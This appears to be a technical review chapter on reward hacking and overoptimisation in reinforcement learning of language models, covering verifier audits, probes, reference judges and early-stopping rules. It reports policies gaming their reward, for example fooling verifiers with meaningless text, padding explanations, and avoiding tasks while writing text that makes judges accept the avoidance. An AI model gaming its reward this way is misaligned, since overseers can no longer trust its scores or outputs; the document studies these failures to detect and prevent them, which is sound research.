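The precision figures come from genuine attempts at the problems, so they don't cover meaningless text. The probes do, but they didn't fully predict which verifier the policy would exploit either. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of the meaningless-text probes from 21 to 11 per cent, but the policy still learned to fool the fine-tuned verifier with meaningless text. The off-the-shelf verifier accepted many probes, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the flaws. That can't be the whole explanation, because a policy with the same starting point found similar flaws in the fine-tuned verifier.

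They recommend verifiers like xVerify, which output a verdict directly. If a verifier writes out its reasoning first, misleading text can influence that reasoning as well as the verdict. The verifiers compared also differ in training data and size, although a version of xVerify with only 0.5 billion parameters resisted the probes just as well.

Accuracy on a fixed test still has some value. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges with at most 81 per cent accuracy made a policy worse, while judges with at least 92 per cent accuracy improved it.

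### Following what the verifier newly rewards

Many tasks have no answer key. In medicine, for instance, developers may give each prompt a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as naming a particular side effect. The verifier marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions with two verifiers. They compared the verifiers with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which used the same rubrics. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria before training. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 per cent in both subjects.

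Every 25 iterations, the researchers had the policy answer 300 test prompts and looked at the criteria that the verifier had not credited at the previous checkpoint but credited now. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier newly credits 400 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 260 of them, the rate is 65 per cent. The rate measures errors that appear during training and excludes those the verifier was already making on the same criteria. It probably understates the problem because it counts only unanimous rejections.

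| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting figures look high partly because borderline criteria can change from unmet to met whenever the policy writes a new answer, so the rise from those figures is better evidence of exploitation. Under the weak verifier, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

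These exploits were much less obvious than meaningless text. The verifier gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, treated unstated claims as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one. Each of these made up roughly a third of the 53,447 errors. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix was similar for both and hardly changed during training. A careful reader could have found these types of error at the start, but could not have predicted how common they would become.

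The rise in medicine also appeared with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the results don't show how much the rates vary between runs.

### A task where the true reward is known

A reference judge can make mistakes too, so a widening gap might partly reflect the judge's errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true reward. Access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policy has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered in each case. The true reward combines the precision and completeness of the citations, with small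 penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

One faulty verifier rewarded an explanation when the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It did not penalize extra features, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5. On 96 held-out cases, the faulty verifier scored the final policy at 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two policies trained on the true reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

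The explanations didn't get longer, so a length check would have missed the padding. A citation count would have revealed it, but only to someone who already knew to check it.

### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested whether a team can predict such failures before training. Their audit uses *probes*, answers written so that their true quality is known. The probes included faithful explanations, partial ones, padded ones and ones that cited only irrelevant features. The audit produces two numbers:

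- *Selection error* is the chance that the verifier gives the worse of two probes the higher score. A tie counts as half an error, so guessing scores 0.5.
- The *signed gap* is the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward. A verifier with a positive gap is *optimistic*, and one with a negative gap is *pessimistic*.

Suppose a verifier scores three explanations. A faithful one has a true reward of 1.0 and scores 0.9, a padded one has a true reward of 0.6 and scores 1.0, and an irrelevant one has a true reward of 0.1 and scores 0.2. The verifier misorders one of the three pairs by ranking the padded explanation above the faithful one, so its selection error is 0.33. The mean signed gap between its scores and the true rewards is (−0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3, or about +0.13, so it overestimates reward on average.

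Selection error matters because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. A verifier that scores every answer 0.2 too high doesn't change the comparison, but one that scores padded answers above faithful ones causes training to reward padding.

The table shows some of the audit results beside the true reward after 150 steps of training. All the policies started at 0.731.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
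|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.043 | negative | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.143 | negative | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Ignores whether cited features are relevant | 0.132 | positive | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the citations are sufficient | 0.208 | positive | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | positive | 0.714 |

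The last verifier has the worst selection error but did less damage than several others. Nearly all the policy's decisions were right from the start, so every answer to a prompt usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps taught the policy nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues account for this by including the share of steps that carry any signal:

loss of true reward ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a signal

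The fitted β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the sufficiency verifier, 82 of 150 steps carried a signal in one run, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.81 × 0.208 × 0.55, or about 0.21. The actual loss relative to the exact verifier's average was 0.20. This is only an approximate check because the fit used a second audit on the training rules. For the verifier that checks only the decision, the formula predicts 0.08, about half the actual loss.

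The audit also showed that a language model used as a judge was less exploitable than the researchers had informally expected. The judge gave the starting policy 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731, but on the audit's probes it had a selection error of only 0.090 and was slightly pessimistic. The policy trained with it finished at 0.865, about as good as with the exact verifier.

In ten further runs with different software, two model families and various settings, the sufficiency verifier always lowered the true reward relative to an exact verifier, but by much less than in the original experiment. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an original average of 0.218, and in seven runs the loss was more than twice its standard error. None of the explanations registered in advance, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, accounted for the difference.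 Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error, although the uncertainty was large. An audit like this can identify a verifier that is likely to mislead a policy, but it can't yet predict how much the true reward will fall.

### Unit tests and generated counterexamples

A team without ground truth for every answer can still make probes from answers it knows to be right. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) did this for *Gaia2*, a benchmark in which AI agents use simulated phone apps. Its verifier compares an agent's actions with a correct sequence, requiring exact matches for details such as email identifiers and using a language model to judge free text. To test the verifier, the researchers altered correct sequences, some in ways that should change the verdict and some in ways that shouldn't.

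These tests are quick to repeat after every change to the verifier, but Froger and colleagues warn that the tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and may not resemble what real agents do. So the researchers also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. On these, the verifier's precision was 99 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for a language model that judged each whole attempt against a list of criteria.

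Reinforcement learning still exposed a flaw in the first version of the verifier. In search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message, the agent learned to send complicated text with no meaningful answer, and the language model accepted it. A general check on message style stopped this exploit.

Another approach is to search for errors automatically. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe a method called REFORM that uses the reward model to find its own false positives. They first train a language model on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad answers. As it writes, they choose each next token from its most likely options by maximising

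reward + α × log(probability of the token)

The reward term steers the answer towards a high score, and the second term keeps it readable and typical of a bad answer. If the generated answer scores above the good answer to the same prompt, it is a counterexample. A similar search with an ordinary model finds good answers that score too low. The method then retrains the reward model with the counterexamples correctly labelled.

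On two safety datasets, REFORM added about 10 per cent more training pairs. On average, the retrained reward models were less affected by padding, repetition and misspellings, but slightly more affected by capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 on the other, differences of three and nine pairs in tests of 512. REFORM's search was only about as effective at finding false positives as simpler methods, such as asking a language model to vary chosen features, but it was clearly better at finding good answers that scored too low. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that it can't generate every possible failure.

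Fixed probes have a similar limit. If a verifier rejects all 471 probes of one kind, its true error rate on such answers could still be about 0.6 per cent. A training run may generate more than a million answers, so an exploit too rare to appear in the probe set can still spread, as one did in the invented training run. The probes also cover only the kinds of answer that someone thought to include or that a search with a different model found, whereas fresh outputs from the current policy include whatever it has learned so far.

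### When the reference judge is fooled too

A small gap is reassuring only if the reference judge can detect the exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where it couldn't. They trained smaller judges to imitate the scores of a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly and others reasoned first, and both kinds agreed with the reference judge about equally on a fixed test.

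When policies were trained with the direct judges, the training reward rose and the reference reward eventually fell, as usual. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored high on both rewards, so they looked successful under the procedure described above.

The researchers read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to avoid the task and write text that made the avoidance look justified. They had already added a rule and formatting safeguards to the reference judge's instructions to prevent such tricks. The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers of one 8-billion-parameter policy to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time.

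One possible cause is that the reasoning judges copied the reference judge's weaknesses when they learned from its written reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that judges led to high reference scores only if they were trained on this reasoning. Such copying can't fully explain why GPT-4.1 made the same mistake, but language models from different companies often share errors, as Kohli found with a panel of nine judges.

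The reference judge's criteria may also be too narrow. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their final medical policy, trained with the strong verifier, with the original model. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 86 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78 per cent when it judged overall quality without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9 per cent was for avoiding faults. Checking the verifier against a stronger judge that used the same rubrics could not reveal this decline in overall quality.

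Even an exact score can fail to reveal an exploit. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their policies on real access rules, the policy that padded its explanations had the highest overall score, 0.779, because citing nearly everything worked well on those rules. Its precision, 0.702, was tied for the lowest.

Giving the reference judge more information may help more than using a larger model. *ContextRL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two judges on 30,000 responses to questions about images, all with the right final answer but faulty reasoning. The table shows the share that each judge marked as wrong.

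| Judge | No reference | Final answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 46% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 51% | 55% | 82% |

The test favours the last column because the researchers built the set from responses that the smaller judge had rejected with the full solution in view and that the larger model had also rejected. The set therefore leaves out errors that the smaller judge missed even with the solution. People checked 1,000 of the responses and confirmed faults in 96 per cent, but this doesn't show how many faulty responses both models would accept.

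A team can depend less on one judge by having people read a few dozen of the highest-scoring outputs at each checkpoint. The readers should include some outputs that both judges accept, since reading only the disagreements would have missed the exploit that Liu and colleagues found.

### How often to check

Checks have to be frequent enough to catch an exploit before it spreads. In the invented training run, a team that checked every 25 steps would have measured a precision of 86 per cent at step 25 and 12 per cent at step 50. A team that checked every 10 steps would have measured 74 per cent at step 30. Real exploits often take longer to appear. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with biases planted in a judge, in which policies took from 68 to 478 steps to begin exploiting one.

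Repeated checks take a lot of compute. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts and three judges, so each check took 900 gradings, each covering a whole rubric. Checking every 25 steps for 450 steps would take 16,200 gradings. Judges that reason before scoring also need a lot of compute. When Liu and colleagues used them for every training reward, the judges needed as many processors as the training itself.

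One way to save money is to run a cheaper check often and call in the reference judge when it changes. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalisation gap*, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view. The team then calculates how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

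The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak verifier, the training reward was highest at or near the end of the run, so it gave no warning that the panel's reward had peaked. But the gap depends on how the policy interprets the rubric, so it can't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

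Another easy check is to reword the policy's responses and score them again. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of process reward models in which 43 per cent of the reward gained in training disappeared when the researchers reworded the responses. If rewording keeps the content but lowers the score, the policy has probably learned a style that the verifier scores highly.

A reference judge can also supply some of the training rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using an exact checker on every tenth step meant that learning slowed instead of stalling. Preventing collapse required using the checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the keyword that triggered false rewards.

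### Retraining the verifier on its errors

Once a check has found false positives, the team can label them and retrain the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that did this for a judge that wrongly accepted certain short pieces of text. Across ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few runs with very many false positives had raised the original average. False positives had caused eight runs on two datasets to collapse with the original judge, but no runs collapsed for this reason with the retrained one.

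Retraining only partly fixed the problem, as a fresh search found new text that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9 to 31 per cent of the time. The study also used only one pairing of policy and judge. A team that retrains its verifier should therefore search for new false positives afterwards, and hold some of the known errors out of the training data to test whether the verifier generalizes beyond the errors it was trained on. The team should also measure the true-positive rate, since a verifier can lower its false-positive rate by rejecting more of everything.

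### Reporting verifier error

Studies of verifiers are hard to compare because many leave out details that affect the error rates. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths verifiers accepted between 54 and 95 per cent of the same correct answers in different notation. Besides the error rates on the policy's own outputs, they recommend that every training study report:

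- the verifier's exact version and settings, and separately those of the judge used for evaluation;
- the results of adversarial probes, and how often the verifier fails to return a valid verdict;
- the reference reward beside the training reward;
- results for the final checkpoint as well as the best one, with more than one run or a measure of variation.

The error rates also need a clear denominator. Mahmoud and colleagues give the weak medical verifier a false-positive rate of 10.3 per cent, a false-negative rate of 6.8 per cent and an agreement rate of 82.9 per cent. These add up to 100, so 10.3 per cent is the share of all criteria, not just unmet ones, that the verifier wrongly credited. If 70 per cent of the criteria were truly unmet, the false-positive rate as defined here would be about 15 per cent.

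## Stopping training when held-out scores fall

A reference judge scores the policy at each checkpoint. If the score starts to fall, the team should stop training and go back to the best checkpoint. This requires a rule for distinguishing a real decline from chance variation, and a judge whose score falls when the policy gets worse.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Early stopping is an old remedy for *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Its score rises on the training examples but falls on held-out ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this from overoptimisation, in which the policy does get better at earning the reward, but the reward no longer matches what people want. An exploit that works on the training prompts often works on new prompts too, so the training reward can keep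 rising on both.

| Score | Overfitting to the prompts | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward, training prompts | rises | rises |
| Training reward, new prompts | levels off or falls | rises |
| Held-out judge, new prompts | levels off or falls | rises, then levels off or falls |

To detect overoptimisation, the team therefore needs a held-out judge as well as held-out prompts. The held-out judge scores the policy but never supplies its reward.

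### How the true reward peaks

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the language model's gold score.

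They measured how far each policy had moved from the starting model with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = average over the policy's answers of log(policy's probability / starting model's probability)

An unchanged policy has a KL of 0. For best-of-N selection, they calculated KL as log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

Let d be the square root of the KL, and let R be the gain in gold score over the starting model. These curves fitted the results:

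- best-of-N: R = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Each method has its own constants a, which sets the size of the early gains, and b, which sets how quickly they turn into losses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it predicted those results well. The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

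The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a / (2b)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1)

The invented values below show how much the peak moves when b rises by 10 per cent.

| Method | a | b | d at the peak | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.3 (about 1,400 samples) |
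| Best-of-N | 1 | 0.22 | 2.3 | 5.2 (about 475 samples) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.33 | 7.6 | 58 |

A small error in b can therefore put the predicted peak far from the real one.

### Why a team can't calculate the peak in advance

To fit a and b, a team needs true scores from a policy that has already moved some way towards the peak, and it can use those scores to watch for the peak directly. Constants from another project may not apply. Gao and colleagues found that b fell smoothly as the proxy got larger but varied less regularly with the number of labels. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method won't suit the other.

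Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. In these experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to the starting model but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too when quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences.

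Commonly used reward models vary widely in how well they withstand optimisation. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 14 of them on maths problems by measuring the area between the proxy reward curve and the true reward curve. Measuring each reward model took more than 500,000 model runs. A standard benchmark design, which pairs a human solution with a wrong answer from GPT-4, explained at most 3 per cent of the variation between reward models. A design that compares three correct answers with three wrong ones, all from a range of models, explained 84 to 94 per cent. Such a benchmark can help a team choose a reward model, but it doesn't show when to stop training.

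Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the number of labels limits the possible gain. In their simplified model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit. With p = 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the logarithm from 11.0 to 13.3 and the limit on the gain by only 10 per cent.

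The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, but not a policy in training. The formula helps explain why more labels allow only slightly more optimisation, but teams can't use it to set a KL budget because they have no direct way to measure p.

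Fresh labels can also move the peak. If a team retrains the reward model k times at equal intervals, and a and b stay the same each time, the formula from Gao and colleagues becomes

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The peak is then k times further from the starting model. Gao and colleagues had not tested those assumptions and expected the formula to fail if the intervals became too short.

### A second reward model trained on separate labels

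A team can train a held-out reward model on labels it already has. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers split about 140,000 human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. One model supplied the training reward, and the other only scored the policy.

The two scores agreed closely early in training. After about 150,000 training samples, the training model began giving the policy higher scores than the held-out model did. This happened with policies and reward models of various sizes, though larger reward models were more robust.

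The held-out score may still be rising when a gap opens between it and the training reward, only more slowly, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that the policy is getting worse. It makes sense to look at some outputs when the gap widens and to consider stopping when the held-out score falls.

Splitting the labels leaves fewer for the training reward. If the formula from Aouad and colleagues holds in practice, halving 140,000 comparisons lowers the limit on the gain by only about 3 per cent, again with p = 1.

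The second model can detect errors caused by chance patterns in one half of the data. Suppose the better answers in the first half often happened to contain bullet points. The first model might learn to reward bullet points, while the second would not. But if labellers preferred bullet points throughout, both models would learn to reward them. The Anthropic researchers warn that the two models may have "correlated robustness failures". For example, their labellers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, and a random split puts that preference in both halves.

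### A practical stopping rule

Held-out scores vary by chance, so stopping at the first fall would end many healthy runs. A typical rule adds *patience*, the number of consecutive falls needed, and a *minimum drop*:

1. At each checkpoint, have the policy answer the same held-out prompts and score the answers with the held-out judge.
2. If the score is the best so far, save that version of the policy.
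3. If the score is lower than at the previous checkpoint, add 1 to a counter. Otherwise, reset the counter to 0.
4. Stop when the counter reaches the chosen patience and the score is below the best by at least the minimum drop.
5. Return to the saved version.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this rule with a patience of two and no minimum drop. The system is for cloud platforms where many customers train models on shared processors. When a run's score falls twice in a row, EvalStop ends the run, keeps its best checkpoint and frees the processors.

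The test used a simulator. In the main experiment, 80 per cent of the 200 jobs were reinforcement learning runs, which the simulator scored after every 15 per cent of training. About 60 per cent of these runs were designed to fail, with scores that peaked 55 to 75 per cent of the way through training and then declined. In healthy runs, the underlying score rose until the end.

| Stopping rule | Share of stopped runs that were failing (precision) | Share of failing runs stopped (recall) | False alarms on healthy runs |
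|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Every run stops at a fixed point | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The rule based on training loss did poorly because the loss levelled off at about the same stage in failing and healthy runs.

The last column appears to include healthy jobs that did not use reinforcement learning. The fixed rule stops every reinforcement-learning run, so its false-alarm rate on healthy ones must be 100 per cent, not 64.5. Adjusting for the other jobs raises the false-alarm rate for two consecutive declines to about 2.3 per cent, which is still low.

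A more serious limitation is that the simulator's failing runs were built to peak and then decline, which is the pattern the rule detects. Real runs may fail differently. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward kept rising under the weak verifier while the reference panel's score levelled off. A rule triggered only by a decline may never stop such a run. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both types of simulated run are idealised, and say the main validation still missing is a test of the rule on records of real training runs.

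EvalStop stopped 93 runs on average with a patience of two but only 2 with a patience of four, because too few checkpoints remained after the peak. Checking after every 5 per cent of training saved 24 per cent of the planned computing, while checking after every 30 per cent saved less than 1 per cent.

### How often chance sets off the rule

The simulator didn't include healthy runs whose true quality had stopped changing. If the noise at each checkpoint is independent, three consecutive scores from such a run are equally likely to appear in any of six orders. One of those orders is a steady decline, so chance alone produces two consecutive falls one time in six, and the probability of this happening at least once in a whole run is much higher.

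| Consecutive falls needed | Chance at any given set of checkpoints | Chance of at least one alarm in 10 checkpoints | Chance in 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 77% | 97% |
| 3 | 1 in 24 | 23% | 47% |
| 4 | 1 in 120 | 4% | 11% |

These figures don't depend on the amount of noise, because the rule depends only on the order of the scores. Scoring more prompts at each checkpoint therefore doesn't help if true quality is flat. It does help if quality is rising, because the extra prompts make noise less likely to hide a real gain. In EvalStop's simulator, the false-alarm rate rose from 0 to 14 per cent as the noise increased.

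If the stopping rule requires a minimum drop, the chance of a false alarm depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose the judge accepts 80 per cent of a policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Also requiring a total drop of at least two standard errors, or 2.5 points, across the three checkpoints lowers the chance of a false alarm at any given set of three from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 18. Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint usually reduces the noise in the comparison, so a smaller minimum drop may be enough.

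Stopping a flat run loses little if the policy would not have improved, but it is a mistake if the policy was about to improve. It is also a mistake to treat the alarm as proof that the reward model has failed. Before drawing that conclusion, the team can score the best and latest checkpoints on fresh prompts. A rise in the share of outliers under InfoRM could also prompt this check. If the team needs a strict limit on false alarms, it can use one of the sequential tests described earlier.

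The best checkpoint's recorded score is likely to be too high, because the rule favors checkpoints whose scores were raised by chance. Among ten checkpoints with the same true score and a standard error of 1.3 points, the highest recorded score is on average about 2 points above the true value. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts gives an unbiased estimate.

### A rule with a proof

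Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a different stopping rule can prevent a fall in the true reward without a held-out judge. The rule uses only the training reward and a limit on how far that reward can differ from the true one.

The proof treats a policy as a list of numbers that record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that action. Each reward function therefore corresponds to the direction in the space of possible policies that raises total reward fastest. The proof measures the difference between the training reward and the true reward by the angle between their directions.

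If the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving straight towards a higher training reward also raises the true reward. But the space of possible policies has edges, because no policy can take an action more than 100 per cent of the time. When training reaches an edge, it has to turn and move along the edge, which still raises the training reward but may lower the true reward.

Let θ be the largest angle that the team believes possible between the two rewards. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

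gain in training reward / change in policy < sin(θ) × largest possible gain per unit of change

If the next step is at an angle φ to the direction of the training reward, the left side equals cos(φ) times the largest possible gain per unit of change. The rule therefore stops training when cos(φ) is less than sin(θ), that is, when φ + θ is more than 90 degrees. The step could then be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction and could lower the true reward. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the gain per unit of change falls below half its largest possible value, and if θ is 60 degrees, when it falls below 87 per cent of that value.

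Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated tasks, such as finding a route across a grid. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but stopping early lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of task. Reward is lost because the rule has to stop training as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could fall, even if most of them would still rise. The loss was smaller when the reward used in training was closer to the true reward.

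The guarantee depends on the angle θ, and if the real angle is larger than the team assumed, the policy may in the worst case lose as much true reward as it would without the rule. For a language model, the list of situations and actions would include every possible text, so a team could only estimate the change in policy from samples. The team could estimate θ by comparing the training reward with expert judgements, but if the answers the experts saw contained no exploits, the estimate could be far too small.

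### When held-out data wears out

A held-out set becomes less reliable as a team uses it to make decisions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists checking a stopping condition among the common causes of this. A few checks in one run may do little harm, but the team may also use the same set to choose the learning rate, the reward model and the next run's settings.

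Dwork and colleagues showed the effect with random data. They made 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. They built a classifier from 500 features that happened to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, and it scored over 63 per cent on both.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the held-out set reveals. If the training and held-out scores are close, it returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. A team could protect a held-out judge this way by having it score two sets of prompts, one for everyday use and one in reserve. Thresholdout would then show whether the scores on the two sets still agreed.

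*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, where entrants can submit many times and see a score each time. The method releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. One version sets the margin at about one standard error of the difference between the two entries. The reasoning, according to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), is that a researcher needs to know only whether a model has improved on the best so far.

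Without such a limit, an entrant can get a good score with no skill. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that submits random guesses, keeps those that score above average, and combines them by majority vote. With 400 random submissions on a test of 4,000 yes-or-no labels, the combined entry should score about 57 per cent on the test, but it would score 50 per cent on new data.

The Ladder works for choosing the best checkpoint, but it hides the declines that a stopping rule depends on. A separate program can monitor the scores and report only when to stop. With ten checkpoints, that report has at most eleven possible outcomes, including no stop. A result from Dwork and colleagues implies that each report can multiply the chance of a misleading result in a later test on the same data by at most 11. In the worst case, the factor could be as high as 161,051 after five runs, so a team should still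 replace its held-out prompts and labels from time to time.

### When the held-out judge shares the errors

Fresh prompts don't help if the held-out judge accepts the same exploits as the training judge. In the invented training run from earlier, the verifier accepted 80 per cent of correct outputs and 95 per cent of exploits. Suppose a held-out judge also accepts 80 per cent of correct outputs. The last three columns show its score if it accepts 20, 70 or 90 per cent of exploits.

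| Step | Correct outputs | Training reward | Held-out score, 20% | Held-out score, 70% | Held-out score, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 80% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| 20 | 94% | 81% | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| 38 | 50% | 87% | 50% | 75% | 85% |

As exploits replace correct outputs, the held-out score falls only if the judge accepts exploits less often than correct outputs. If the judge accepts 70 per cent of exploits, the score gives a late and weak warning. If it accepts 90 per cent, the score rises while half of the outputs become wrong, and a stopping rule would fail at any patience setting.

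Gao and colleagues also note that real reward models tend to share errors, so results from their artificial setup may not apply to real training. A judge built from a different base model and different people's labels is likely to share fewer errors with the reward model than one trained on the other half of the same labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking the final system's reward and also testing it with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

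Before training starts, a team can also probe the held-out judge as it would a verifier, using probes that include exploits earlier policies learned. If the judge accepts those exploits as often as it accepts correct answers, the team needs a different judge.
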